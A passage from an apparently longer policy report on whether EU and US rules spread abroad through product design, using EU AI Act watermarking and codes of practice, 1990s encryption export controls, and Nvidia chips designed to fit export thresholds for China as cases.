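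The delay came partly because the technical standards and guidance companies need were not ready. The British law firm Slaughter and May reports in *The EU AI Act* that the standards were still missing after the August deadline. The Omnibus also took machinery off the list of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply in full, and Slaughter and May describe whether medical devices should follow as an open question. The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would take them off the list too. Siegmann and Anderljung expected medical devices to show a Brussels Effect only if the Act added new requirements, and it may end up adding few.

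Some lighter duties do apply. Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish information about those models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI system and put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers the same day. By late August it had not acted against any company, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

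### Companies that cite the Act

The largest body of company statements comes from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the Thomson Reuters Foundation runs with UNESCO. Their report *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) presents the data. The initiative combines companies' public documents with their survey answers, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*.

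Hajdari reports that 13% of the 2,973 companies the Foundation analyzed had a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those cited the AI Act. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. The Foundation calls this evidence of a Brussels Effect that is visible but not yet broad.

Multiplying the percentages gives about 386 companies with a framework, 205 that cite the Act, and 96 of those outside the EU. The 96 are about 3% of the whole sample. American companies make up 35% of them, or about 34, and just over half of those, about 18, are in information technology. The 47% figure therefore rests on a fairly small group of companies, nearly a fifth of them American technology firms.

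The 47% also depends on where the companies in the dataset are based. If two-thirds of them were outside the EU, for example, EU companies would be citing the Act more than twice as often as the others. A rate for each region would be more informative than a share of the total.

Euronews' introduction says that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but that can't be inferred from where they are headquartered. As the same article explains later, the Act binds foreign companies whose AI systems people use in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this extraterritorial reach from cases in which companies adopt EU rules for other reasons. An American software company that cites the Act because it has customers in Germany is complying with the law. It would be evidence of a de facto Brussels Effect only if the company also gave its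 American customers what the Act requires.

The Foundation's data on company practices show that companies can cite the Act without changing their products. Non-EU companies that cite the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data. Yet only 12.4% of companies worldwide had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those companies had not worked out how to do it in practice. Governance documents are also cheap to apply everywhere, since one board can oversee AI for every country, whereas human review needs more staff as use grows.

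Companies' silence is also an unreliable guide to what they are doing. *EU AI Act Readiness* (2026) screened 50 European AI companies using only their public pages and found that 96% had published no position on the Act, although it classed 74% as making high-risk systems. Fourteen of the companies already held a certificate or licence in a regulated sector, such as a CE mark for a medical device or a French banking licence, but none had published an assessment of what the Act would add. Some may have done one privately, and they had little reason to publish anything because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect.

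### Signing the codes of practice

Signing a code of practice commits a company to more than a mention in an annual report does. The EU has two voluntary codes under the AI Act. The code for general-purpose models dates from July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The second code, on marking AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by August 2026. Meta signed this one, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*.

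Slaughter and May report that companies face pressure to sign the codes, both from the AI Office and because competitors have signed. The Commission offers signatories "increased trust", but the codes state that following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company may therefore sign as much to keep good relations with a regulator as because it has decided to change its products.

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but evidence from the first year is not very encouraging. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found that some had published only a paragraph or two, and questioned whether large signatories would keep their commitments. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* contrasts leading commercial developers with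 open-source providers such as Hugging Face, which had published detailed templates. The Commission could not yet enforce the requirement, so the commercial developers were probably waiting to see how little it would accept.

Commitments can also depend on what competitors do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and signatories of the general-purpose code about "marginal-risk" clauses, which could let a developer consider releasing a riskier model if rivals had already released unsafe ones. The AI Office told the companies that they could use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with evidence. Even so, a competitor outside the EU's reach could in principle lead a company that had promised to follow European rules to loosen its safeguards.

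### Marking AI-written text

The duty to mark AI-generated content is a cleaner test, because two large American companies have responded to it differently. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to mark text to comply with the Act, but Anthropic applied its mark worldwide and OpenAI limited its mark to the EU.

The watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one it uses. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can calculate how likely it is that the model wrote a passage. The developer does not have to retrain the model, because the method changes only how the model picks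 among words it was already considering. In Siegmann and Anderljung's terms this is a late fork, so a separate European version should be cheap to make.

Anthropic marks text from all models launched since 2 August 2026 wherever it offers them, including through its programming interface, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* notes that users cannot turn the mark off. Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep evaluating other approaches.

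In August, Information Age expected OpenAI to apply its marks worldwide too. On 5 October the company announced, in an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), that it was extending its marking to text in the EU. The mark covers text from ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and developers who use OpenAI's models in their own products can opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Bonk (2026), in *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*, also describes the measure as a response to the EU's transparency rules.

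Anthropic marks text worldwide, applying an EU rule to customers elsewhere although no law there requires it. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty, but it covers images, video and audio, not text, so it cannot explain Anthropic's decision. OpenAI clearly chose a regional version.

It is unclear why two similar companies chose differently. Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may have been managing its computing capacity, because running separate versions of a model for different regions can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to switch the mark on by location, or it may have expected to lose more from marking everyone's text. The prospect of a watermark provoked anger among programmers and writers, many of whom feared it would lower the quality of the text. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on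 quality. It also cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which users of marked and unmarked versions of the Gemini chatbot gave similar ratings.

The Act makes a regional version risky. It can reach a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of its system, and an American user can post an unmarked article anywhere. The Commission's guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not be enough on its own to trigger the marking duty, but Slaughter and May point out that providers still do not know how to prove a use was unforeseeable. A company worried about this has a reason to mark everything, even if it could easily identify its European users.

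Anthropic's watermark goes further than the EU AI Act requires in some respects. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, and the Commission's guidelines give translation as another example, but Claude's translations are still watermarked. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) makes a similar criticism about proofreading. Anthropic replies that the pattern exists only in words the model chose, so a lightly corrected text may contain too few of them for the pattern to be detected. American users therefore get stricter marking than European law requires, largely because the method does not distinguish exempt uses from others.

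The worldwide marking of AI-generated images is weaker evidence of a Brussels Effect. OpenAI began attaching signed origin data to its images in 2024, more than two years before the EU duty applied. Google DeepMind published its text-marking method the same year, after trying it on Gemini, and United Nations University notes that Google's system now covers text, images, audio and video. Companies had their own reasons to label images, such as concern about fakes, and California now requires labelling too.

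Providers had until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of models launched before August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). These older models are a useful extra test of vendor behaviour, because a developer that plans to retire a model soon has little reason to build region-specific marking for it, and may mark its output everywhere or remove it from Europe.

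### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

Technology companies have held products back from the EU, but mostly because of laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024 Apple announced it would not release its Apple Intelligence features there that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires large platforms to open their systems to competitors. It released them on European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its Llama models that process both images and text, citing unpredictable regulation. The main dispute was over data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training.

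Both companies were in conflict with EU regulators at the time, so their explanations served a purpose beyond informing customers. Apple still gave up something by delaying, since European buyers had less reason to choose a new iPhone. Meta gave up less by withholding a model that it distributed free. Both companies withheld only single features or models and continued to offer their other products in Europe.

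*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes a related change in how American companies respond to EU digital law. Many had applied the EU's privacy rules to all their customers because one system was easier to run. After the Digital Services Act of 2022, some redesigned only their European services or made versions specific to Europe. The article still predicts that the AI Act's rules will spread beyond the EU, partly because running separate governance systems for each market is expensive and risky.

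Slaughter and May expect that the AI Act could lead some providers to delay or withhold features in Europe, particularly where they can comply only by changing the model itself. They expect some providers in that position to change the model for everyone instead.

### The case for and against a Brussels Effect

Supporters of the view that the Act will shape products abroad can point to the size of American firms' European business. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, argues that the Act imposes heavy costs on American firms because they are the leading suppliers of AI to the EU. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that wants the rules simplified, and presents this as a reason for concern. But companies with that much European revenue are the least likely to leave the EU market, and staying in it is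 the first condition for a Brussels Effect.

A single version for everyone is also likely when a rule affects a large general-purpose model itself. A safety test that the EU requires before release covers the same model that Americans will use, and so do documentation and risk assessments. Much of this work, however, would not change anything a user sees.

The evidence against firms applying EU rules worldwide comes from rules that affect how a product behaves. OpenAI limited its text mark to the EU within about two months of the duty taking effect. Anthropic is looking for ways to narrow its own mark. If it finds a reliable one, the best current example of a firm applying an EU rule worldwide could disappear without any change in the law.

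Few governments are copying the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, found that only Peru had passed similar laws and only Canada and Brazil were preparing them. The law firm Slaughter and May adds South Korea, whose AI law also sorts uses by risk. If the United States, Britain and China keep lighter or different rules, the market for a separate non-EU version of a device will stay large.

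Vendors' responses may also differ between chatbots and medical software. A chatbot provider can change a setting for millions of users within hours and needs no regulator's permission to leave its American version unchanged. A maker of medical AI that adds the Act's event logs to its European product would have to decide whether to add them in the United States too, where a significant change to a cleared device can require a new regulatory submission. Some makers will probably find it cheaper to put the logs in every new product but leave products already on sale in America unchanged.

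## A completed case: encryption software under US export controls

Device makers and AI companies are still adjusting to European rules, so the long-run effect on their products is unknown. US export controls on encryption software are a completed case. For most of the 1990s, they kept strong encryption out of the products that vendors could freely sell abroad. The government lifted nearly all of these limits in January 2000, so we can compare what vendors sold before and after. The case bears on AI only by analogy because the software was conventional.

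### The 40-bit limit

Encryption software scrambles data with a key, a string of bits that the recipient needs to unscramble it. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, which an eavesdropper can try one after another.

By the mid-1990s, 40-bit keys gave little protection. In January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found one in eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). A year later, finding one took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. At that speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years, although a network of nearly 100,000 personal computers later broke one in less than a day. Nobody had publicly broken a 128-bit key by early 2001.

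The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so a vendor needed a licence to export it. Officials could refuse without giving a reason, and the vendor could not appeal. A 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, made it easier to export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. After one government review, the vendor could sell such a program in most countries without further approval. To qualify, the program had to use one or both of two named ciphers and prevent users from changing the key length. The vendor also had to encrypt sample data from the State Department and return the correct result. The National Research Council found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise.

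Stronger products had been on sale for years in the United States, where no limit applied. In 1977 the government adopted a standard with 56-bit keys for its own unclassified data. By 1986 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had certified more than 400 products that used the standard, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

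### What vendors sold at home and abroad

In early 1996, Netscape offered two editions of its web browser. It gave one away over the internet and kept that edition's encryption within the export limit because people abroad could download it. It sold the other in a box in the United States and Canada. The boxed edition used 128-bit keys by default when an American customer connected to an American server.

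Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM, sold Notes, a program that groups of employees used to share documents and messages. In January 1996 it won permission to export a version with 64-bit keys, as Washington Technology's *Lotus Breaks Cryptography Coalition* reported. In return, Lotus gave the US government access to 24 of the 64 bits. The government then had to search only 2⁴⁰ possible keys, the same number as for ordinary exported software, while any other eavesdropper had to search all 2⁶⁴, about 17 million times as many. American and Canadian customers got an edition with 64-bit keys that disclosed none of the bits, and the two editions could exchange messages.

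The deal depended on foreign customers accepting software whose encryption the US government could break far more easily than anyone else could. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official, told Washington Technology that customers might reject it, but that if they accepted it, other vendors might make similar deals. A Lotus spokesman called it a short-term and less than ideal solution, and said the company would keep pressing for looser controls.

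Most makers of general-purpose software sold one version with weak encryption everywhere. In *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, Under Secretary of Commerce Reinsch (1996) summarised for the Senate a 1995 market study by the Commerce Department and the NSA. The study found that vendors had designed the vast majority of word processors, databases and similar programs with encryption so that they could be exported, which meant keys of 40 bits or fewer.

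Microsoft took a similar approach with Windows NT 4.0, which it shipped worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one. Windows accepted only modules whose makers had shown Microsoft their government's permission. Microsoft could therefore sell one operating system with encryption that varied by national law. The National Research Council expected many American customers to keep the weak module.

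Companies whose products only protected data could not sell a weak version, because customers bought the products for security. Many of these companies sold only in the United States, according to Reinsch. This was a form of withdrawal, although the rules that kept them out of foreign markets were their own government's.

Some vendors removed encryption altogether. The National Research Council heard from a company that had stripped all cryptographic functions from a product, including those that check a user's identity, which were exempt from the rules. The council's committee thought small companies, which had no export lawyers to tell them about such exemptions, were the most likely to leave encryption out.

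The table summarizes the main responses around 1996.

| Product | Sold in the United States | Sold abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Most word processors, databases and similar programs with encryption | 40 bits or fewer | The same |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 40-bit module, which customers could replace | 40-bit module |
| Netscape browser | 128 bits in the box, 40 bits in the free download | 40 bits |
| Lotus Notes 4 | 64 bits | 64 bits, with 24 open to the US government |
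| Many specialised security products | Strong encryption | Nothing |

The differences between vendors fit the theory fairly well. Under the theory, a vendor sells one version when its customers barely mind the restriction, and few people chose a word processor for its encryption. Customers bought Notes for group work, but the National Research Council thought it would not have been viable without encryption, so Lotus had more reason to pay for two editions. This explanation rests on a handful of named products and on Reinsch's summary of the rest, so it may not hold for every vendor.

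### How the weaker version spread at home

Many companies gave American customers the export version of their software, even though changing a key length is easy. The National Research Council explains that a second version cost relatively little to write but much more to market, manufacture, support and maintain. A program that ran on 50 kinds of computer system already came in 50 forms, and a second level of encryption doubled that number. About half of the American industry's sales were to foreign customers, so a domestic edition had to recover its extra cost from the other half, where demand for strong encryption was rarely high enough.

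The export rules also discouraged the usual and cheapest way to make two versions, which was to put the encryption in a separate module and swap it for each market. Officials claimed control over any product with an open interface for encryption, even if the product itself contained no encryption, because a foreign customer could plug in a strong module. One vendor told the committee that it was reluctant to use modules even inside its own code, in case they kept the product from passing review. The alternative was to spread the encryption throughout the program, which would have meant developing two largely separate products. Another vendor, whose customers assembled its main product from modules, found no sensible way to make it easily exportable, and its American customers ended up with much weaker encryption than they would otherwise have had.

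Netscape paid for a strong domestic edition, but many Americans still used the weak one. The weak edition was a free download, which was much more convenient than a boxed copy, and the committee reports that it was far more widely deployed in the United States. Netscape could not easily offer the strong edition online because the rules were unclear about whether uploading a program counted as exporting it. A 1994 State Department letter seemed to allow online distribution if only computers in the United States and Canada could reach the files, but the letter was not binding in anyone else's case. A vendor's product list can therefore be a misleading guide to what its customers use.

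The National Research Council concluded that the controls pushed major vendors towards a "lowest common denominator" that would pass export review and still sell at home. It gave no figures for how many Americans had the weaker versions. It also noted that few people anywhere used encryption, so some customers would probably have had weak protection even without the controls.

The controls' effect on the home market was partly deliberate. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Clinton administration wanted to influence the encryption available to Americans but doubted that it could change domestic law. It used export controls instead, because most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. The FBI told the National Research Council that the controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption products in the United States. When the FBI's director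 asked for limits on domestic products in 1997, the administration left its policy unchanged.

This resembles a de facto Brussels Effect, except that it made the product less secure. Few American customers would have noticed, because a program with a 40-bit key looks and works like one with a 128-bit key.

### Claimed losses and measured losses

The industry argued that it was losing foreign customers to rivals because of the controls. Katz (1997), in *Prepared Statement of Roberta Katz*, made this argument to a House subcommittee as Netscape's general counsel and on behalf of two trade associations. Katz testified that foreign customers wanted the same 128-bit keys as Americans, and that Siemens Nixdorf in Germany and a British product called Stronghold already offered them. The administration's latest policy let companies export 56-bit products for two years while they developed a way for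 the authorities to recover keys. Katz objected to this policy too, noting that Netscape would go through four or five product cycles in that time.

The testimony says the industry had lost sales but gives no amount, not even for Netscape. Other groups published figures. The table gives three industry estimates that the National Research Council collected, including those of the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project, which both represent technology companies. The Congressional Research Service reports the last estimate in the table, from the Economic Strategy Institute.

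| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association | $160 million | Known losses in 1993, from a survey it cited |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Company revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion a year | Possible loss of encryption sales in 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion | Losses across the whole US economy by 2002 |

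Only the first figure counts losses that companies said had already happened. The Business Software Alliance's figure for the same year is about 40 to 55 times as large because it counts revenue that companies might lose. The Economic Strategy Institute's estimate also includes slower growth in other industries and savings that businesses would miss.

The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, partly because it was hard to decide what to count. A vendor that lost a spreadsheet sale because of weak encryption lost the price of the whole spreadsheet, but customers rarely gave their reasons. A foreign company that never invited American bids might have expected trouble with licences or thought American products too expensive. National security officials believed the industry's figures were considerably overstated.

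The government's attempt to measure the damage also failed. The Commerce Department sent a questionnaire to about 200 companies and posted it on the internet, but only 36 replied. Reinsch concluded that many firms could not or would not quantify the effects. The low response is only weak evidence that the losses were small, because some companies told the National Research Council they feared that criticising the controls publicly would hurt their next licence application.

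Reinsch, who was defending the administration's policy, told the Senate the effect on general-purpose software had been minimal so far because American companies had few foreign competitors. That seems plausible for word processors in 1996. But for specialised security products, the study found real competition from Britain, Germany and Israel. Sources in about half of the countries it covered believed US controls had reduced the American market share. These were opinions gathered through embassies, and companies that had never sold abroad could not estimate how many sales they had lost.

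### Rivals abroad

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) is the fullest count of foreign competitors. It found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 products from 29 countries in a December 1997 survey. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that the survey classed as strong, with keys longer than the 56-bit standard. It also counted 512 foreign companies, including distributors and manufacturers.

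The researchers, from George Washington University and the security company Network Associates, started with the earlier survey's database. They posted requests for information on internet newsgroups and mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, where they found most of the new entries. They found the 149 new products in three weeks and thought a longer search would find many more. Some of the 149 may be products that the earlier survey missed. Five came from a Mexican company founded in 1996, before the earlier survey ended.

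Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition of companies and other groups lobbying against the controls, paid for part of the work. Network Associates also had a commercial interest in looser rules. The count is still useful because the report names the products, so others could check them. It shows that foreign buyers had alternatives, but not how many bought one.

The NSA tested 28 foreign products for the 1995 study and found that some were less secure than their makers claimed, according to the press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. Customers could not easily test encryption themselves, so a foreign product labeled as having a strong cipher could win a sale from an American product accurately labeled as 40-bit. Hoffman and colleagues judged that foreign and American products were comparable in quality on average.

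Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, is the best documented case of a rival gaining from the controls. It sold internet banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking, according to a government advisory group that Hoffman and colleagues quote. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so it had used the weak encryption in American products to sell other software.

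Brokat advertised that its software could "top up" an American 40-bit browser to 128 bits during a banking session, without replacing the browser. The Irish-British company Baltimore Technologies sold a similar product. Netscape could therefore keep its users and still lose the business of selling secure banking systems to their banks, which a count of lost browser sales would not have included.

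American companies also practiced regulatory arbitrage by moving work abroad. Network Associates could not export PGP, its 128-bit encryption program, but it could legally export a book containing the program's specifications. It arranged for a Swiss company to write its own version from the book, without technical help, and a Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Hoffman and colleagues also name RSA and Sun as American companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where export rules were looser. Software suits this kind of arbitrage because a small team can rebuild a program from a published design.

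### One strong version after January 2000

The government loosened the limit in stages. From the end of 1996, vendors could export keys of any length if the product allowed key recovery, in which a third party kept a copy of the key and would give it to the authorities when legally required. They could export 56-bit products without key recovery only if they promised to add it within two years. In 1998 the administration dropped that requirement for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger encryption to more kinds of customer, including insurers and health organisations.

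The rules of 14 January 2000 ended most of the remaining limits. After one technical review, a vendor could export retail products with keys of any length without a licence to every country except seven that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Vendors still had to report some exports. The Congressional Research Service notes that the government also simplified exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union, in October 2000.

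Netscape responded by offering 128-bit encryption to users worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. Lotus had been selling Notes in six kits with different levels of encryption, including separate kits for France. *US export regulation changes*, a notice to customers, announced that customers would no longer have to choose between kits because release 5.0.4 met the new standard for strong encryption. Lotus could also immediately ship its existing North American editions abroad, except to the seven excluded countries.

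The timing is good evidence that the export rules had caused the split. Customers abroad spoke the same languages and used the same computers before and after January 2000, but both companies stopped selling them weaker encryption once the law allowed them to export stronger encryption. The French kits are a partial exception, because France had its own restrictions on encryption and had recently announced that it was relaxing them. Lotus still told customers to check the import rules in countries such as France and China.

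Both vendors could switch quickly because each already had a strong edition and needed only one technical review to export it. But Notes still supported the old export keys at least two years after the rule ended. HCL's *SPR # GGEB4UCV9Q fixed in 5.0.10 release*, a March 2002 entry in the Notes fix list, describes a change to the key that the software used for mail to people with an international licence.

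Relaxing the controls did not settle the argument about lost sales. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had warned that ending the controls would not by itself secure foreign markets, partly because organisations take time to build new products into their systems. A bank that had installed Brokat's software had little reason to remove it when Netscape's encryption improved. Sales after 2000 would therefore be a poor measure of the sales lost to the controls before then.

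### How far the case carries over to AI

The export rule controlled one number, which officials could check with a short test, and vendors did not have to show that a second version was safe or effective. Medical AI is harder to split into versions, because a regulator may ask for new clinical evidence for each claim. Yet Harrison.ai and other medical vendors sell different versions in the United States and Europe, even though encryption vendors often avoided a second version that needed no such evidence.

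The most likely reason is that buyers notice the difference. A radiologist can see whether the software marks the image, while few people in 1996 knew how long their word processor's encryption key was. This suggests that rules on features buyers rarely notice, such as event logs or technical documentation, will spread to other markets more easily than rules on what the software shows its users. The encryption case also shows that this spread can be harmful, since customers who do not notice a feature will not notice when it gets worse.

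The low cost of copying matters mainly for AI that users can download. Netscape could not control who downloaded its browser, so it limited the free edition's encryption to the strength allowed for export. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download likewise has a reason to build it to the strictest rules it expects to face. A chatbot runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can check a user's location and change the response, although Anthropic said it had no durable way to do this for its text watermark. Hospital software is even easier to vary by jurisdiction, because the vendor sells it under contract and knows where each customer is.

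Export controls can help foreign competitors in a way that safety rules do not. Brokat could offer German banks 128-bit encryption because the American limit did not apply to it, whereas a company selling medical AI in Germany has to meet the same European rules as its American rivals. How much export controls on AI help foreign competitors depends on whether those competitors can make a similar product. Encryption methods were public, and Brokat, founded in 1994, could compete within a few years. Advanced AI chips are much harder to make, so a chipmaker that designs a weaker product to meet an export limit may keep foreign customers that an encryption vendor would have lost.

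## Product specifications: AI chips, computing services and AI software under export controls

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run large AI models. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, has limited which of these chips Nvidia can sell to China. Many of the limits are numerical, so anyone can compare them with the speeds of a vendor's chips to see how closely it builds to a rule, which is rarely possible with medical software.

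### Building to the number

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits, requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. The data-exchange limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. This speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that must constantly share results.

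Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s, and the newer H100 at 900 GB/s. For China, Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which exchanged data at 400 GB/s but did AI calculations as fast as the originals. A chip needed an export licence only if it reached the limits for both calculation speed and data transfer speed, so slower data transfer was enough to avoid one.

BIS came to believe that chips with the slower links could still offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", in words quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

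In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on links and tightened the limits on computing performance, using two measures. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. According to CSET, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if its performance was 4,800 or more, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in a band below those thresholds to China. A chip with a performance between 1,600 and 2,400 avoided both requirements only if its density was below 3.2.

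Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line". Writing three weeks after BIS announced the new rules, they reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips and would start mass production within a month. Nvidia could move this fast because it was limiting a design it already made, which made a second version cheap in the terms of the theory.

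The H20 was slower than the H100 only on the measures BIS now used. BIS had dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same 900 GB/s as the H100. BIS had no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and the H20's was 4,000 GB/s, more than the H100's. When a trained model writes text, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) from memory for each new word, so memory bandwidth often determines the speed. Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at this task, although it has about 15% of the H100's processing performance.

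BIS next limited memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The new threshold was 1,400 GB/s, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favour with major firms*. Notebookcheck, a hardware news site, reports that the restrictions cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in written-down stock and $2.5 billion in lost revenue. The worked example of regional versions left out this cost. A chip built for one market may have few buyers elsewhere if the rule changes before the vendor has sold it. The government later reversed the ban, but shipments were slow to resume, partly because Nvidia had agreed to give the government a share of the revenue and the details were unsettled.

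To meet the new limit, Nvidia made the RTX 6000D, a reduced version of its RTX Pro 6000 professional graphics card. Its memory bandwidth was reportedly 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s under the threshold. According to Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips*, the card has 84 gigabytes of memory instead of 96, and 19,968 processor cores instead of 24,064, which lowers its computing speed from 126 to 97 trillion operations per second.

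The original card has 32 memory chips and reads them at about 1,792 GB/s, while the RTX 6000D has 28 chips. Removing four chips alone would have left the speed at about 1,568 GB/s, still over the limit, so Nvidia must also have run the remaining memory about 11% slower. Together, the two changes bring the speed to 1,398 GB/s, which is hard to explain except by the limit.

These figures are less certain than those for the earlier chips. BIS did not publish the April limit as a regulation, and Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* notes that Nvidia published no formal specifications for the card. Both numbers in the comparison therefore come from press reports, although the teardown confirms the missing memory.

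Chinese companies showed little interest in the card. Tom's Hardware reports that a consumer graphics card, available in China through unofficial sellers, cost half as much and was faster by some measures. China had also told its largest technology companies not to buy Nvidia chips, which may be the main reason for the weak demand.

| Limit | Chip | Chip's value | What Nvidia cut |
|---|---|---|---|
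| October 2022: links below 600 GB/s | A800 | 400 GB/s | Links, from the A100's 600 GB/s |
| October 2022: links below 600 GB/s | H800 | 400 GB/s | Links, from the H100's 900 GB/s |
| October 2023: performance below 2,400 and density below 3.2 | H20 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Performance, from the H100's 15,824 |
| April 2025: memory bandwidth below 1,400 GB/s (reported) | RTX 6000D | 1,398 GB/s (reported) | Memory bandwidth, from about 1,792 GB/s, plus cores and memory size |
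| April 2025: the same | B30A (the US refused it) | About 4,000 GB/s | One of two processor dies and half the memory of the B300 |
| January 2026: performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | H200 | About 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s | Nothing |

In each of the first four rows, Nvidia designed a chip to stay within the limit, and after each of the first three, BIS changed the limit to cover whatever the latest chip did well. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, which announced the 2023 rules, described the density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds". The threshold stopped Nvidia from selling large numbers of small, efficient chips, but it did not cover memory. According to CSET, the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. A vendor in Nvidia's position can expect to sell each design for a year or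 two.

BIS has also tried rules that are harder to design around. Its 2023 limits were much looser for chips not "designed or marketed" for data centres, and officials could judge this from a chip's features or the company's press releases. As with the intended use of a medical device, the vendor's own description of the product helps determine which rules apply. BIS also counted the performance of a whole circuit board, so a vendor could not escape the limits by putting several weak chips on one board.

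### A refused chip and an approved one

In 2025 Nvidia also designed the B30A, based on Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. Nvidia's standard Blackwell data-centre chips, the B200 and B300, join two processor dies (pieces of silicon) in one package. The B30A would have had one die and four stacks of memory, and would have kept Nvidia's fast links between chips, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia's new B30A chip*.

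Nvidia could not have sold the B30A without a licence. The B300 reads its memory at about 8,000 GB/s, so the B30A, as half a B300, would reach about 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times the April limit. These figures do not support Jon Peddie Research's description of the design as suited to compliance with export limits. Nvidia proposed the design to the government, and in November 2025 the press reported that the White House had turned it down.

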